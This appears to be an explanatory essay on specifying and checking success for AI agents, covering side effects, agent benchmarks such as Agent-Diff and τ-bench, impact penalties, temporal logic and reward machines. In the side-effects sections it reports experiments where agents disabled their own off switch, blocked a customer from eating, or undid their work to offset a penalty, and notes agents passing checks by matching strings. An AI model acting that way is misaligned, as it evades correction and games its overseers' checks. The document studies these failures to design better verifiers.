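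The find-out label is too strict for some tasks. "Find the file named paper.tex and rename it kr.tex" requires the agent to change the fact it has to find out. Golden and Weld (1996), in *Representing Sensing Actions*, therefore introduced a label called *initially*. Golden, in *Leap Before You Look*, explains that an agent with such a goal must finish knowing whether the condition was true when it received the goal. The agent can change the condition after learning its initial value, but changing it earlier would obscure that value. An agent could carry out "find out when the budget review is, then move it to Friday" and still report that the review had been on Monday.

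This gives an exact required change. Let w be the calendar and k the answers the owner has received. For "find out when the budget review is", the acceptable pairs are

G = {((w0, k0), (wT, kT)) : kT contains the day of the review in w0}.

A criterion that looks only at the end state cannot replace this set if the starting state varies. Suppose the review ends up on Friday and the owner has received the answer "Friday". The agent succeeded if the review was on Friday from the start, but failed if it moved the review there from Monday. Requests for information therefore need the comparison with the initial state more than most ordinary changes do, so they are not a counterexample to the definition.

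G still gives the wrong result in a shared calendar. If a colleague moves the review from Monday to Wednesday while the agent is looking it up, the correct answer according to G is Monday, but the owner would rather hear Wednesday. A better criterion uses sN, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. In sN the review is on Wednesday, so "Wednesday" is correct. An agent that itself moves the review from Monday to Friday and answers "Friday" still fails, because without the agent the review would be on Monday.

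Some questions also require the agent to determine whether its search was complete. If the owner asks "do I have anything else on Friday?", the agent may find nothing because nothing else is scheduled or because it looked only at the morning. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) presents a planner, XII, that distinguishes these cases. One database holds facts, and a second records the topics on which the first is complete. If XII can't find a fact in the first database, it checks the second. If the topic is covered there, XII treats the statement as false, and otherwise as unknown. The UNIX command "ls -a", for example, lists every file in a folder, so after running it XII can treat any file missing from the list as absent from the folder.

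The planner also uses these records to decide when to stop searching. In an example from Golden and colleagues, a user wants an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. The agent queries the airline and finds none. Unless it has a record that the answer covered all the airline's flights, it will go on to query travel agents for the same information.

A complete answer can also become incomplete. If someone adds an entry after the agent has read Friday's calendar, "nothing else" may be wrong by the time the owner reads it. XII's design assumed that no such changes happened unnoticed, though the working agent relaxed this assumption by putting expiry times on its beliefs.

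Golden also makes knowledge part of ordinary changes. In his planner's language, an agent satisfies a condition only if the condition holds at the end and the agent knows that it does. The agent that moved the review by typing its plan into the wrong field would therefore not be finished until it had looked at the calendar. This seems too much to require for success, since the owner has what she wanted either way, but it is reasonable to require before an agent reports success.

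These planning languages describe what the agent knows, but an agent could look up the review, learn the day and never tell the owner. When she says "find out", she nearly always means "and tell me", so k in the definition above contains the answers she has received.

### Order and manner

Suppose an airline requires its agent to check a customer's identity before changing a booking. One agent does this, while another changes the booking first and checks afterwards. If the customer is genuine, both attempts end with the same booking and a completed check, but only the first agent followed the rule. With the next customer, the second agent could change a booking for an impostor.

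The verifier needs very little history to tell them apart. It can add one item to the state, with three possible values: neither step has happened, the check came first, or the change came first. The instruction then requires a correct booking and the value "the check came first". Many systems already record when each step happened, so adding this item often takes little work. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, can express such rules directly.

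The planning languages of the 1990s make a similar distinction. Under a hands-off goal, the agent may not change a condition at all. Golden also describes "tidiness" goals, which let the agent change a condition as long as it restores the initial value by the end. If the agent moves the design review to Thursday and then back to Wednesday, it meets a tidiness goal, which depends only on the start and end values, but violates a hands-off goal, which also covers the time between. An owner who says "don't touch the design review" probably means hands-off, especially if every move notifies her colleagues.

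Instructions about manner are harder to handle. If the owner says "decline politely", the verifier can add the text of the agent's reply to the state, but it still needs a standard for deciding which replies are polite. Defining G as the set of pairs in which the final state contains a polite refusal would be correct but of little use to anyone writing a checker. Enlarging the state is enough for instructions about order because, in that case, the original state lacks only a fact about the attempt.

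### Acts of communication

Some instructions ask the agent to say something to somebody. The easiest cases are those where saying it makes it true. Searle calls such utterances declarations, and his example is pronouncing a couple man and wife. "Approve the expense claim" is similar, because once an agent with the necessary authority records its approval, the claim is approved and the required change is already in the application's data.

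"Tell the team that the review has moved" is harder, because it is unclear how far the state should extend. It could include the agent's sent messages, the team's inboxes or what the team members know. The owner cares about what they know, since she wants them to turn up on Friday. But the agent cannot make them read a message, and a verifier can rarely observe what they know. In von Wright's terms, the delivered message is most naturally the result of telling someone, and the team's attendance is a consequence. If the owner says "make sure the team knows", she is asking for more, and the agent should probably wait for replies.

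A planner can take into account what other people know if it has a model of their knowledge. The research project PACO-PLUS extended a knowledge-based planner to dialogue, so that it could plan conversational acts along with other actions. But a planner's model of what a colleague knows is only an estimate, and a verifier that relied on the agent's model would accept the agent's beliefs even when they were wrong.

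The message must also be true. If the review is now at 11:00 on Friday and the agent tells the team 10:00, it has sent a message but failed the task. The verifier therefore has to compare the message with the calendar in the final state. This comparison is less useful for an apology, because most of what matters about an apology is neither true nor false. Adding its text to the state lets a verifier confirm that the agent sent something to the design team, but somebody still has to judge whether "we regret any confusion" is an apology.

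### When every criterion becomes a state criterion

Each of these repairs adds something to the state, and nothing in the definition limits how much one may add. Write the whole history of an attempt as

hT = (s0, a0, s1, a1, …, sT),

where a0 is the agent's first action, a1 its second, and so on. Let C be any set of histories that somebody wants to count as successful. Now redefine the state so that it always contains the history so far. The final state is then hT, and the attempt succeeds if hT is in C. Any criterion that depends only on what happened has thus become an end-state criterion. The difference between end-state and change criteria has also disappeared, because the final state now contains s0.

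Strict action matching is one of these criteria, and a definition that permits it gives no reason to prefer testing outcomes.

The objection does not apply to every criterion. Even a complete history omits what would have happened without the agent, and what the agent watching the quiet inbox would have done if the boss had sent a message. But the history includes nearly everything a checker could read from a log.

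Allowing only a short summary of the history would not avoid triviality, because a short summary is enough for action matching. The identity rule needs just three values, and matching a reference sequence of four actions needs only six, since the verifier has to remember whether the agent has matched none, one, two, three or four of them so far, or has departed from the sequence.

A designer should add a piece of history, a message or somebody's knowledge to the state only if the instruction or a rule the agent works under requires it, and should decide this before seeing any attempts. The airline's rule mentions the order of two steps, so their order belongs in the state. A record of clicks does not belong there when the instruction is "Move the budget review to Friday", because it doesn't mention clicks. But if the owner is testing the calendar's new drag feature and says "drag the budget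 review to Friday", the clicks do belong in the state, and an agent that edits the form instead has failed.

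## What must stay the same

The instruction "Move the budget review to Friday" doesn't mention clicks, so a verifier can ignore them. It doesn't mention the dentist appointment either, but the calendar's owner would be angry if the agent moved it. The definition so far therefore requires all other entries to stay where they were, an assumption that is only roughly right for a real calendar.

### What an instruction leaves out

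People usually name only the change they want, because a list of everything that should stay the same would never end. The owner would have to mention the other two entries, next week's entries, her contacts and her inbox.

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the frame problem, which is how to specify what an action does *not* change. The example calendar contains nine facts: a title, a day and an hour for each of three entries. Moving the review to Friday at 11:00 changes two of them. A logical description that gives only these two changes does not imply that the dentist appointment is still at 10:00. Covering all the unchanged facts takes seven more statements, and every other kind of action needs its own set.

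*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that preventing side effects poses the same challenge as the frame problem, because a designer has to consider every aspect of the environment that the agent should not affect. But the frame problem is about what an action does leave unchanged, while the side-effects problem is about what an agent *should* leave unchanged. A program can often assume that anything the description of an action omits stays the same. It is less safe to assume that anything an instruction omits should stay the same. If the budget review had a meeting room booked for Monday, the agent should probably release it, although the owner said nothing about a room.

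We can write the definition so that it separates these cases. Let D be the set of changes the agent made between s0 and sT, Q the changes the instruction requires, and P any further changes it permits. The attempt succeeds if

Q ⊆ D ⊆ Q ∪ P.

In words, the agent made every required change, and any other change it made was permitted. If the instruction leaves a choice, as with the seven free hours on Friday, the condition has to hold for only one acceptable Q. Any change in D outside Q and P is a side effect. The instruction usually makes Q fairly clear, and most of the difficulty is deciding what belongs in P.

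### Comparing the records before and after

Agent-Diff, the benchmark by Pysklo and colleagues, turns this condition into a procedure that a program can follow. Agents work on replicas of four office services: Google Calendar, the messaging service Slack, the file store Box and the project tracker Linear. Each replica keeps its data in tables, with one row per record, and each record has a primary key, an identifier that stays the same when the contents change. The checker works as follows:

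1. It copies all the tables before the agent starts and again after it stops.
2. It compares the copies and lists the records that the agent added, deleted or modified. A modified record has the same key in both copies but different contents.
3. It matches these changes against assertions. Each assertion gives a type of change, a table, conditions on the record's fields and the number of records expected.
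4. It sets aside changes to fields that the task's designers chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update.
5. It fails the task if any other change remains, even if every assertion holds.

Suppose an agent carries out the instruction about the budget review twice from the same starting calendar. In one run it also moves the dentist appointment, perhaps to keep Friday morning free for the meeting.

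| Key | Entry | Before | After the clean run | After the run with a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Budget review | Monday 10:00 | Friday 11:00 | Friday 11:00 |
| 2 | Design review | Wednesday 10:00 | Wednesday 10:00 | Wednesday 10:00 |
| 3 | Dentist | Friday 10:00 | Friday 10:00 | Friday 15:00 |

The test needs one assertion, which is that the events table contains exactly one modified record with the title "Budget review", the day Friday and an hour other than 10:00. The checker ignores the time of the last update.

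After the clean run, no records have been added or deleted, and only record 1 has been modified. Its day, hour and time of last update have changed. The assertion accounts for the day and the hour, and the checker ignores the update time. No unexplained change remains, so the agent passes.

After the other run, the list of modified records contains records 1 and 3. The assertion still holds, because exactly one modified record meets its conditions. But no assertion accounts for the dentist appointment's new hour, so the agent fails. A checker that only looked for a budget review on Friday would have passed both runs.

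An agent that deletes the Monday entry and creates a new one on Friday would also fail. The checker would find record 1 deleted and record 4 added, but no record modified. It therefore counts the review as "moved" only if the primary key stays the same. If the entry had nothing attached to it, the designer should write assertions that allow either editing the entry or replacing it.

Pysklo and colleagues call their rule a closed-world invariant, but it covers only what is in the tables. They leave out notifications, reasoning that the agent cannot see them and that they are irrelevant to the evaluation. In the calendar example, though, a mistaken notice to six colleagues could be the most annoying side effect. A designer who cares about this can add a table of sent notices.

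### Partial success and clean success

Agent-Diff has 224 tasks: 60 for Google Calendar, 59 for Slack, 57 for Linear and 48 for Box. Pysklo and colleagues picked types of request at random and had language models write tasks around them, including the assertions and, in some cases, the starting data. Human reviewers then checked that each task was feasible. The shortest solution to a task takes 5.3 requests on average and 24 at most. In one Box task, the agent must find two copies of a text on Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy and tag the other if it mentions Argentina.

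Nine models attempted every task three times in each of three conditions: with no service documentation, with documentation for the relevant service, and with documentation for all four services. Without documentation, DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, with a score of 88.1 and a pass rate of 76%, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, with a score of 38.0 and a pass rate of 29%. Most of the models were inexpensive, so these results are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026.

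An agent passes a task only if it satisfies every assertion and causes no side effects. Its score is the percentage of assertions across all tasks that it satisfied in runs without side effects. Grok 4.1 Fast had a score of 74.9 but passed only 52% of the tasks. For example, suppose there were 100 tasks with four assertions each. An agent that passed 52 of them would satisfy 208 of the 400 assertions in those tasks alone. It would reach 75% if it caused no side effects in the other 48 and satisfied an average of just under two assertions in each.

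This gap comes from runs that had no side effects but were incomplete. Side effects alone could not produce it, because a run with a side effect scores zero on both measures. The gap also depends on how the assertions are distributed across tasks, since a task with ten assertions counts ten times as much in the score as a task with one. Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly lower than Grok 4.1 Fast, at 73.8, but passed 67% of the tasks. On this evidence, it is the better choice for a user who wants finished work.

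These pass rates do not show how often side effects caused the failure. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives a rough indication. It describes a test of 12 models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Microsoft sorted the failed runs by their main cause. On average, 12.1% involved a wrong change to the data, a category that includes side effects but also changes to the wrong record and breaches of policy. Failures to recover from tool errors and unsuccessful lookups accounted for 77.5%. Some of these runs may also have had side effects, since each run was assigned only one main cause.

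### Ignore, forbid or penalise

A designer can ignore all changes outside Q, which puts every possible change in P, or forbid them all, which leaves P empty. A designer can also penalise each change according to how serious it is, instead of classing it as either inside or outside P.

| What else changed | Ignore all | Forbid all | Penalise by seriousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | success | success | no penalty |
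| Time of last update | success | failure | little or no penalty |
| Dentist moved to 15:00 | success | failure | moderate penalty |
| All other entries deleted | success | failure | large penalty |

Ignoring other changes is the easiest rule to implement, but it is hard to defend for an agent that handles anything valuable. Ullrich and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys a flight but also submits the credit card details to a third party. A checker that tests only for the booking would accept this. τ-bench compares whole databases, so Pysklo and colleagues seem to be mistaken when they write that it has the same weakness.

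OpenApps, the benchmark by Ullrich and colleagues, allows no other changes. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the complete state of the applications equals a stored target state, and 0 otherwise. This works for simple tasks such as adding "buy milk" to a list, where the instruction determines the result. It would not work for the budget review, because a single target state contains only one of Friday's seven free hours, and an agent that chose any of the other six would fail. ThinkingBox has the same limitation because it compares hashes of the final and expected databases. A hash is a short code computed from data, and almost any difference in the data produces a different code. AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, is less rigid and combines tests of the required result with tests for "collateral damage".

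Forbidding all other changes would rule out many harmless by-products and some unavoidable ones. Opening an invitation may mark it as read, and searching for a free hour may leave a search history. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. A rule against every irreversible change would forbid the omelette even if the user wanted it.

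This is a good objection to an empty P, but not to forbidding changes by default. Agent-Diff's list of ignored fields already permits some harmless by-products. A designer can find most of the necessary ones by completing the task in several ways and recording what changes every time. If the designer leaves one off the list, a correct attempt will fail and somebody will probably find the omission. If the designer instead lists the forbidden changes and omits one, a harmful attempt will pass and nobody will have a reason to recheck it. For tests in a controlled environment, "forbidden unless listed" is therefore the better rule, even if it causes more false rejections at first.

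Agent-Diff gives a score of zero whether the agent wrongly moves one appointment or empties the calendar. This is acceptable for judging whether the agent succeeded, but it is a problem for training, because once an agent has caused one side effect, causing more doesn't lower its score. A graded penalty solves this, but the agent may then cause side effects when the reward for the task outweighs the penalty.

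In 1994, planning researchers avoided this trade-off with a strict ranking, inspired by Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being. Their planner accepted two kinds of standing constraint, "dont-disturb" and "restore". Only "dont-disturb" constraints took precedence over the user's goals, so the planner had to give up any goal it could not achieve without violating one. The user could choose "dont-disturb" for "never delete an entry" and "restore" for "leave my files the way you found them".

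Constraints and penalties both require someone to decide how serious each side effect is. A judge can do this case by case, and the verifier built by Rosset and colleagues searches for actions the user did not request.

### Penalties that need no list

A test designer can list the permitted changes in advance, but a user's own calendar, inbox and files contain too much for that. Researchers in reinforcement learning have therefore looked for general measures of disruption. In the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent's total reward at each step is the reward for the task minus β times a penalty, where the designer chooses β. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the starting state. Their measure, called relative reachability, is

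d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here x runs over all |S| possible states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there in any number of steps and 0 otherwise. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

Suppose the agent can move the budget review freely between Monday and Friday, and can permanently delete the dentist appointment, the design review, or both. This gives eight states. At the start the agent can reach all eight, and it still can after moving the budget review, so the penalty for the move is 0. If it deletes the dentist appointment, it loses access to the four states that include the appointment, and the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. If it deletes the design review as well, it can reach only two states, and the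 penalty rises to 6/8 = 0.75.

A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 whether the agent makes one deletion or two, so if the task itself requires something irreversible, the agent has no reason to avoid further damage. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid world, a simulated board of squares, where the agent had to push a box out of its way. Any push made the starting position impossible to restore, but pushing the box into a corner also left the box stuck. With the simpler measure, the agent took the shortest path and pushed the box into the corner, while with relative reachability it took a slightly longer path that left the box movable.

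But the simplest version of relative reachability gives a penalty of 0 to the agent that moved the dentist appointment to 15:00, because the agent can move the entry back and so every state is still reachable. In another version, R is lower if x takes more steps to reach. This penalises moving the appointment, but also moving the review, which the owner asked for. Both versions measure what the agent can still do, but the owner cares about getting to the dentist on time. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That would help, but it requires some of the work that a general penalty was meant to avoid.

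*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the states with a set of other goals. According to *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent that keeps its ability to pursue arbitrary goals often also keeps its ability to pursue the correct one, which the designer may have failed to specify. The other goals need not resemble what the designer wanted. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated goals led to cautious but effective behaviour.

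This penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that counting both helps to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. In one of the 2018 experiments, for example, the agent could disable its own off switch. With one choice of baseline, it did so when penalties counted only losses, but not when they counted all differences. However, counting gains may also lead an agent to avoid improvements that people want.

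Krakovna and colleagues (2020) start from the more intuitive idea that an agent should avoid side effects because the user may later want something else done in the same environment. For example, the owner might next ask the agent to add the dentist's address to the appointment. The agent in their paper earns an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks from the state it leaves behind, so deleting the appointment would reduce this reward.

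One experiment used grid worlds where an agent collected coins and could leave boxes stuck against the walls. With two boxes, an agent whose only extra reward was for keeping its actions reversible caused two side effects per attempt, the same as an agent with no extra reward, because collecting a coin was already irreversible. An agent rewarded for staying able to complete future tasks caused none. With three boxes, the exact method for computing the future-task reward ran out of memory. An agent using a neural network to approximate it caused 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

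### Choosing the baseline

All these penalties need a baseline. The starting state, s0, is the easiest choice, but it penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, it cannot be brought back. When the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility with s0 as the baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. They call this *interference*. Similarly, if a colleague wanted to delete the design review permanently, a calendar agent would have a reason to block the colleague's access.

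The alternative is to compare the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, called sN above. Since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the agent gets no penalty for letting it happen. But this baseline can produce the opposite mistake. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

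The 2018 paper recommends preventing offsetting with a *stepwise* baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is then penalized only once for saving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing its work. The method also simulates what would happen next if the agent took no further action, to catch delayed damage such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt.

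Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues argued against the stepwise baseline. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. They therefore recommend comparing with inaction from the beginning, where the vase stays intact. They prove that, with this baseline, their future-tasks method avoids interference in deterministic environments. But their main experiments did not include the conveyor-belt vase test that revealed offsetting in 2018, so this only partly answers the earlier problem.

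sN is the better choice for a verifier that judges a finished attempt. With sN, the verifier doesn't count a colleague's changes against the agent, and the agent can't pass by offsetting, because undoing the required change fails the task.

Doing nothing is not always a sensible default. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. With the stepwise baseline, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because a crash would have spilled it anyway.

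### From grid worlds to language-model agents

The experiments described above used small grid worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their exact measure is not practical for anything more complex. The measure requires calculating the reachability of every state from every other state. If entries may overlap, three calendar entries in a working week of 40 hourly slots have 64,000 possible arrangements, which form about four billion ordered pairs. Agent-Diff and ThinkingBox test language-model agents, but they detect side effects by comparing records and do not use a general penalty.

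*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* addresses part of this problem by extending attainable utility preservation. It replaces the exact values of the other goals with arbitrary scoring functions. In principle, a language model could provide these scores and account for people's dislike of missing dentist appointments. The method also adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent is running, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for controlling error rates. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but it doesn't guarantee the outcome of any single attempt. The designer still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

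## Writing the goal as a formula or a program

After deciding which outcomes are acceptable, a designer has to express that decision in a form a checker can evaluate. A formal specification does this with a formula or program that returns true or false. Specification languages range from lists of facts to ordinary code. Richer languages cover more instructions but make it harder to see whether the specification matches what the user asked for.

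### Facts and quantifiers

The simplest format is named after STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. A state is a set of facts, and a goal is a conjunction of facts that must all hold at the end. Each kind of action has preconditions, along with a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. Moving the budget review deletes the fact giving its old time and adds one giving its new time. Facts on neither list stay as they were, which is how STRIPS avoids the frame problem.

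In this format, the goal for the example calendar could be

at(budget-review, Friday, 11:00) ∧ at(dentist, Friday, 10:00) ∧ at(design-review, Wednesday, 10:00).

The last two facts are necessary because a goal doesn't restrict the facts it leaves out. But the conjunction is too narrow, since it requires 11:00 even though the owner would accept any free hour.

PDDL, a standard language for planning problems since 1998, solves this problem in its richer versions, which allow "not", "or" and quantifiers. The first fact then becomes

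∃h (at(budget-review, Friday, h) ∧ ¬∃e (e ≠ budget-review ∧ at(e, Friday, h))).

In words, the review is on Friday at some hour when there is no other entry.

BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of household activities for simulated robots, shows why quantifiers matter beyond calendar tasks. Suppose a robot has to put a candle in every gift basket, written as ∀b ∃c inside(c, b). With four baskets and four candles, there are 24 ways to put one candle in each basket, and the formula accepts them all. A plain conjunction of facts would have to name a specific candle for each basket, so it would accept only one.

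All these goals are end-state criteria. Such criteria are enough in planning because a PDDL problem lists the initial facts next to the goal. For an instruction such as "delete the older copy", the state would need extra facts recording what the folder contained at the start.

### Conditions on the whole attempt

Under the goals above, the dentist appointment only has to be in the right place at the end. An agent could move it to 15:00 and then back. To forbid this, a specification has to cover every state along the way. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, can do so. An LTL formula is true or false at a position in a sequence of states. Tuli, Li and colleagues, in *Instruction Following in Text-Based Games*, give the standard definitions, which amount to the following at position i:

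- *next* φ: φ is true at position i + 1.
- *eventually* φ: φ is true at position i or some later position.
- *always* φ: φ is true at position i and every later position.
- φ *until* ψ: ψ is true at some position j, which is i or later, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j.

Let "review" stand for "the budget review is at a free hour on Friday" and "dentist" for "the dentist appointment is on Friday at 10:00". A natural first attempt at the calendar task is

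eventually(review) ∧ always(dentist).

This has two faults. An agent that moves the review to Friday and then back to Monday satisfies the first part, because the review was on Friday at some point. And "always" has no end, so if the owner herself reschedules the dentist a day later, the formula becomes false and the agent has failed. Let "stops" be true only in sT, the state in which the agent stops. A better formula is

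dentist until (stops ∧ review ∧ dentist).

The appointment now has to stay in place until the agent stops, and the review has to be on Friday at that moment. Without the second "dentist", the agent could move the appointment with its last action, because "until" doesn't require its left side to hold at position j.

An LTL formula can also test the starting state, because any part outside a temporal operator applies to the first position. Adding "the review is on another day" at the front turns the formula into a change criterion. It is harder to require that the dentist appointment stay at its original time, whatever that time is, because LTL has no expression for "the hour it had before". The author needs a separate clause for each of the 40 hourly slots in the week, while a program that keeps a copy of the old calendar needs only one comparison.

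A checker can evaluate a formula while the agent works by rewriting it after every step to keep only the remaining requirements. This procedure is called progression. In an example from Tuli and colleagues, the player of a cooking game must eventually have a carrot and eventually have an apple. Once the player picks up the carrot, the formula shrinks to "eventually has an apple". The calendar formula stays the same as long as the appointment is in place and the agent is still working. If the appointment moves, the formula becomes false. When the agent stops, it becomes either true or false.

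Tuli and colleagues used formulas of this kind to make agents follow instructions. They first trained an existing agent on games from which they had removed the instructions, and it did about as well as before. The agent rarely opened the cookbook containing the recipe, so it usually did not know what to cook. They then gave an agent the instructions as LTL formulas, with a bonus of 1 for satisfying a formula and a penalty of 1 for violating it, and this agent did better. Translating the text was easy because the game's instructions follow a few fixed patterns. But they wrote the instruction to look at the cookbook as "next, the cookbook is examined" rather than "eventually", which would have been a more natural reading. An agent that opened the fridge first would therefore have violated the formula.

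### Automata that track progress

One can also write a temporal condition as a small machine that changes state as events occur. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u0, F, δu, δr⟩. U is a finite set of states, u0 is the initial state, and F is a set of terminal states. The function δu gives the next machine state for every combination of events, and δr gives the reward.

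In their example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine moves from u0 to u1 when the robot picks up the coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, the attempt ends with a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the attempt with no reward.

Suppose the calendar's owner says "ask the team first, then move the budget review to Friday". A reward machine for this instruction could have the following transitions:

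| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 (team not asked) | agent asks the team | u1 | 0 |
| u0 (team not asked) | agent moves the review, or stops | end | 0 |
| u1 (team asked) | agent stops with the review at a free hour on Friday | end | 1 |
| u1 (team asked) | agent stops with the review anywhere else | end | 0 |
| either | dentist appointment moves | end | 0 |

The three-valued item that recorded whether the airline's agent had checked a customer's identity first was in effect a small reward machine too.

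Such a machine helps with training as well as checking. The reward for moving the review depends on whether the agent has already asked the team, so the calendar alone does not determine it. The calendar and the machine state together determine the reward, so standard learning methods apply when the agent is given both. The agent can also inspect the machine to learn that the task has two stages, whereas an ordinary reward function only returns numbers.

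Reward machines can handle sequences, loops and conditions, but a machine with finitely many states cannot count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of counting how often the agent has reached some state. In an office, a reward machine could not express "send exactly as many apologies as there were declined invitations" if the number of invitations had no upper bound. With only six colleagues, the machine could express this by using more states.

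A more serious weakness is the labelling function, which decides after each step which events have occurred. The machine specifies exactly what follows from an event without defining what counts as one. For example, the labelling function has to recognise when the agent has "asked the team", and a message such as "FYI, Friday might work better" could reasonably count either way.

### What training on a formula cannot guarantee

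Instead of designing a reward, developers can train an agent to maximise the probability that an LTL formula is true. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a finite number of interactions with an unknown environment, if and only if a fixed number of steps always suffices to decide whether the formula is true. Under this guarantee, the policy's probability of success is within a chosen ε of the best possible, with a chosen probability of at least 1 − δ.

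"The review is on Friday for the next two steps" meets this condition. "Eventually" does not, because an agent that has not succeeded yet may still succeed. Neither does "always", because an agent that has complied so far may still fail.

They illustrate the problem with two environments. In the first, action a1 takes the agent to its goal with a small probability p and otherwise leaves it where it is, while action a2 takes it to a dead end with the same probability p. In the second, the effects are swapped. An agent that always chooses the right action is certain to reach the goal eventually, however small p is, and one that always chooses the wrong action never will. But the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and it can find out only by seeing one of the rare transitions. The probability of seeing one in N interactions is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million and N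 is 10,000, that is about 1%. Otherwise, the agent has to guess, and a wrong guess means certain failure. More training would help for this p, but for any N there is a p so small that the agent will almost certainly have to guess.

The usual reward objective avoids the problem by discounting, which makes later rewards worth less. If success takes a million steps on average, its discounted value is close to zero, so an agent that never learns the right action loses almost nothing. "Eventually" gives success after a million steps the same value as success after two.

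For agents that work on computers, the simplest remedy is a deadline. "The review is on Friday within 30 actions" can be judged true or false after 30 actions, and most evaluations already have such a limit. Yang and colleagues also mention two other remedies. One is to make assumptions about the environment, and in their example, knowing a minimum value of p would be enough. The other is to replace LTL with a related language whose operators have different meanings. Their theorem concerns guarantees for every possible environment, so it doesn't imply that training on "eventually" fails in a typical one. It also doesn't affect a checker that only evaluates finished attempts.

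### Comparing databases

Few benchmarks for language-model agents use temporal logic. Most use a program that inspects the final state. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an influential example, defines the reward for an attempt as r = r_action × r_output. The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to a stored goal database, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information.

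In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that matched the amounts to the wrong options would also pass, because the messages only have to contain those characters.

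A single goal database works only if the task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ensured this by revising the instructions for the simulated customer. They ran an agent on a first version, read the transcript, removed any ambiguity they found, and repeated the process until they were certain none remained. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones that agents rarely or never solved. Revising the calendar task this way would mean that the owner asks for 11:00. Removing ambiguity makes checking fast and objective, but the benchmark then lacks much of the vagueness of real requests.

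Yao and colleagues note that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent might issue a return without asking the customer to confirm. Later audits showed that it isn't necessary either, because some goal databases were wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed every task. In one, the stored solution exchanged an item for the identical item, although the shop's rules require a different version. In another, the stored solution gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, which the airline's rules allow only if the customer changes or cancels the booking. *SABER* estimates that such errors limited any agent to about 70% in the airline tasks and 92% in the retail tasks.

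Despite the repeated trials, they also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions to be underspecified. One customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one of them. Their corrected version, τ-bench Verified, adds detail to the instructions and sometimes accepts several outcomes. For one booking, the agent may now register 0, 3, 6 or 9 bags. In such cases the goal is a set of acceptable final states, which matches the definition of a required change.

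The corrections changed the ranking of the models. On the original airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.3%, Qwen3-Thinking 49.3% and GPT-5 45.3%. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 came first with 78.9%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 72.1% and Qwen3-Thinking with 58.5%. Clearer instructions probably account for some of the improvement, because they make the tasks easier, but the original scores were still a poor basis for choosing among these models.

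Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks is stricter and drops the faulty ones, which leaves 26 of the 50. It excludes tasks for reasons such as wrong passenger details in the stored answers, cancellations that the airline's rules forbid, and requests for dates that have already passed. Dropping tasks avoids arguments about how to repair them, but each of the remaining 26 then accounts for almost four percentage points of an agent's score.

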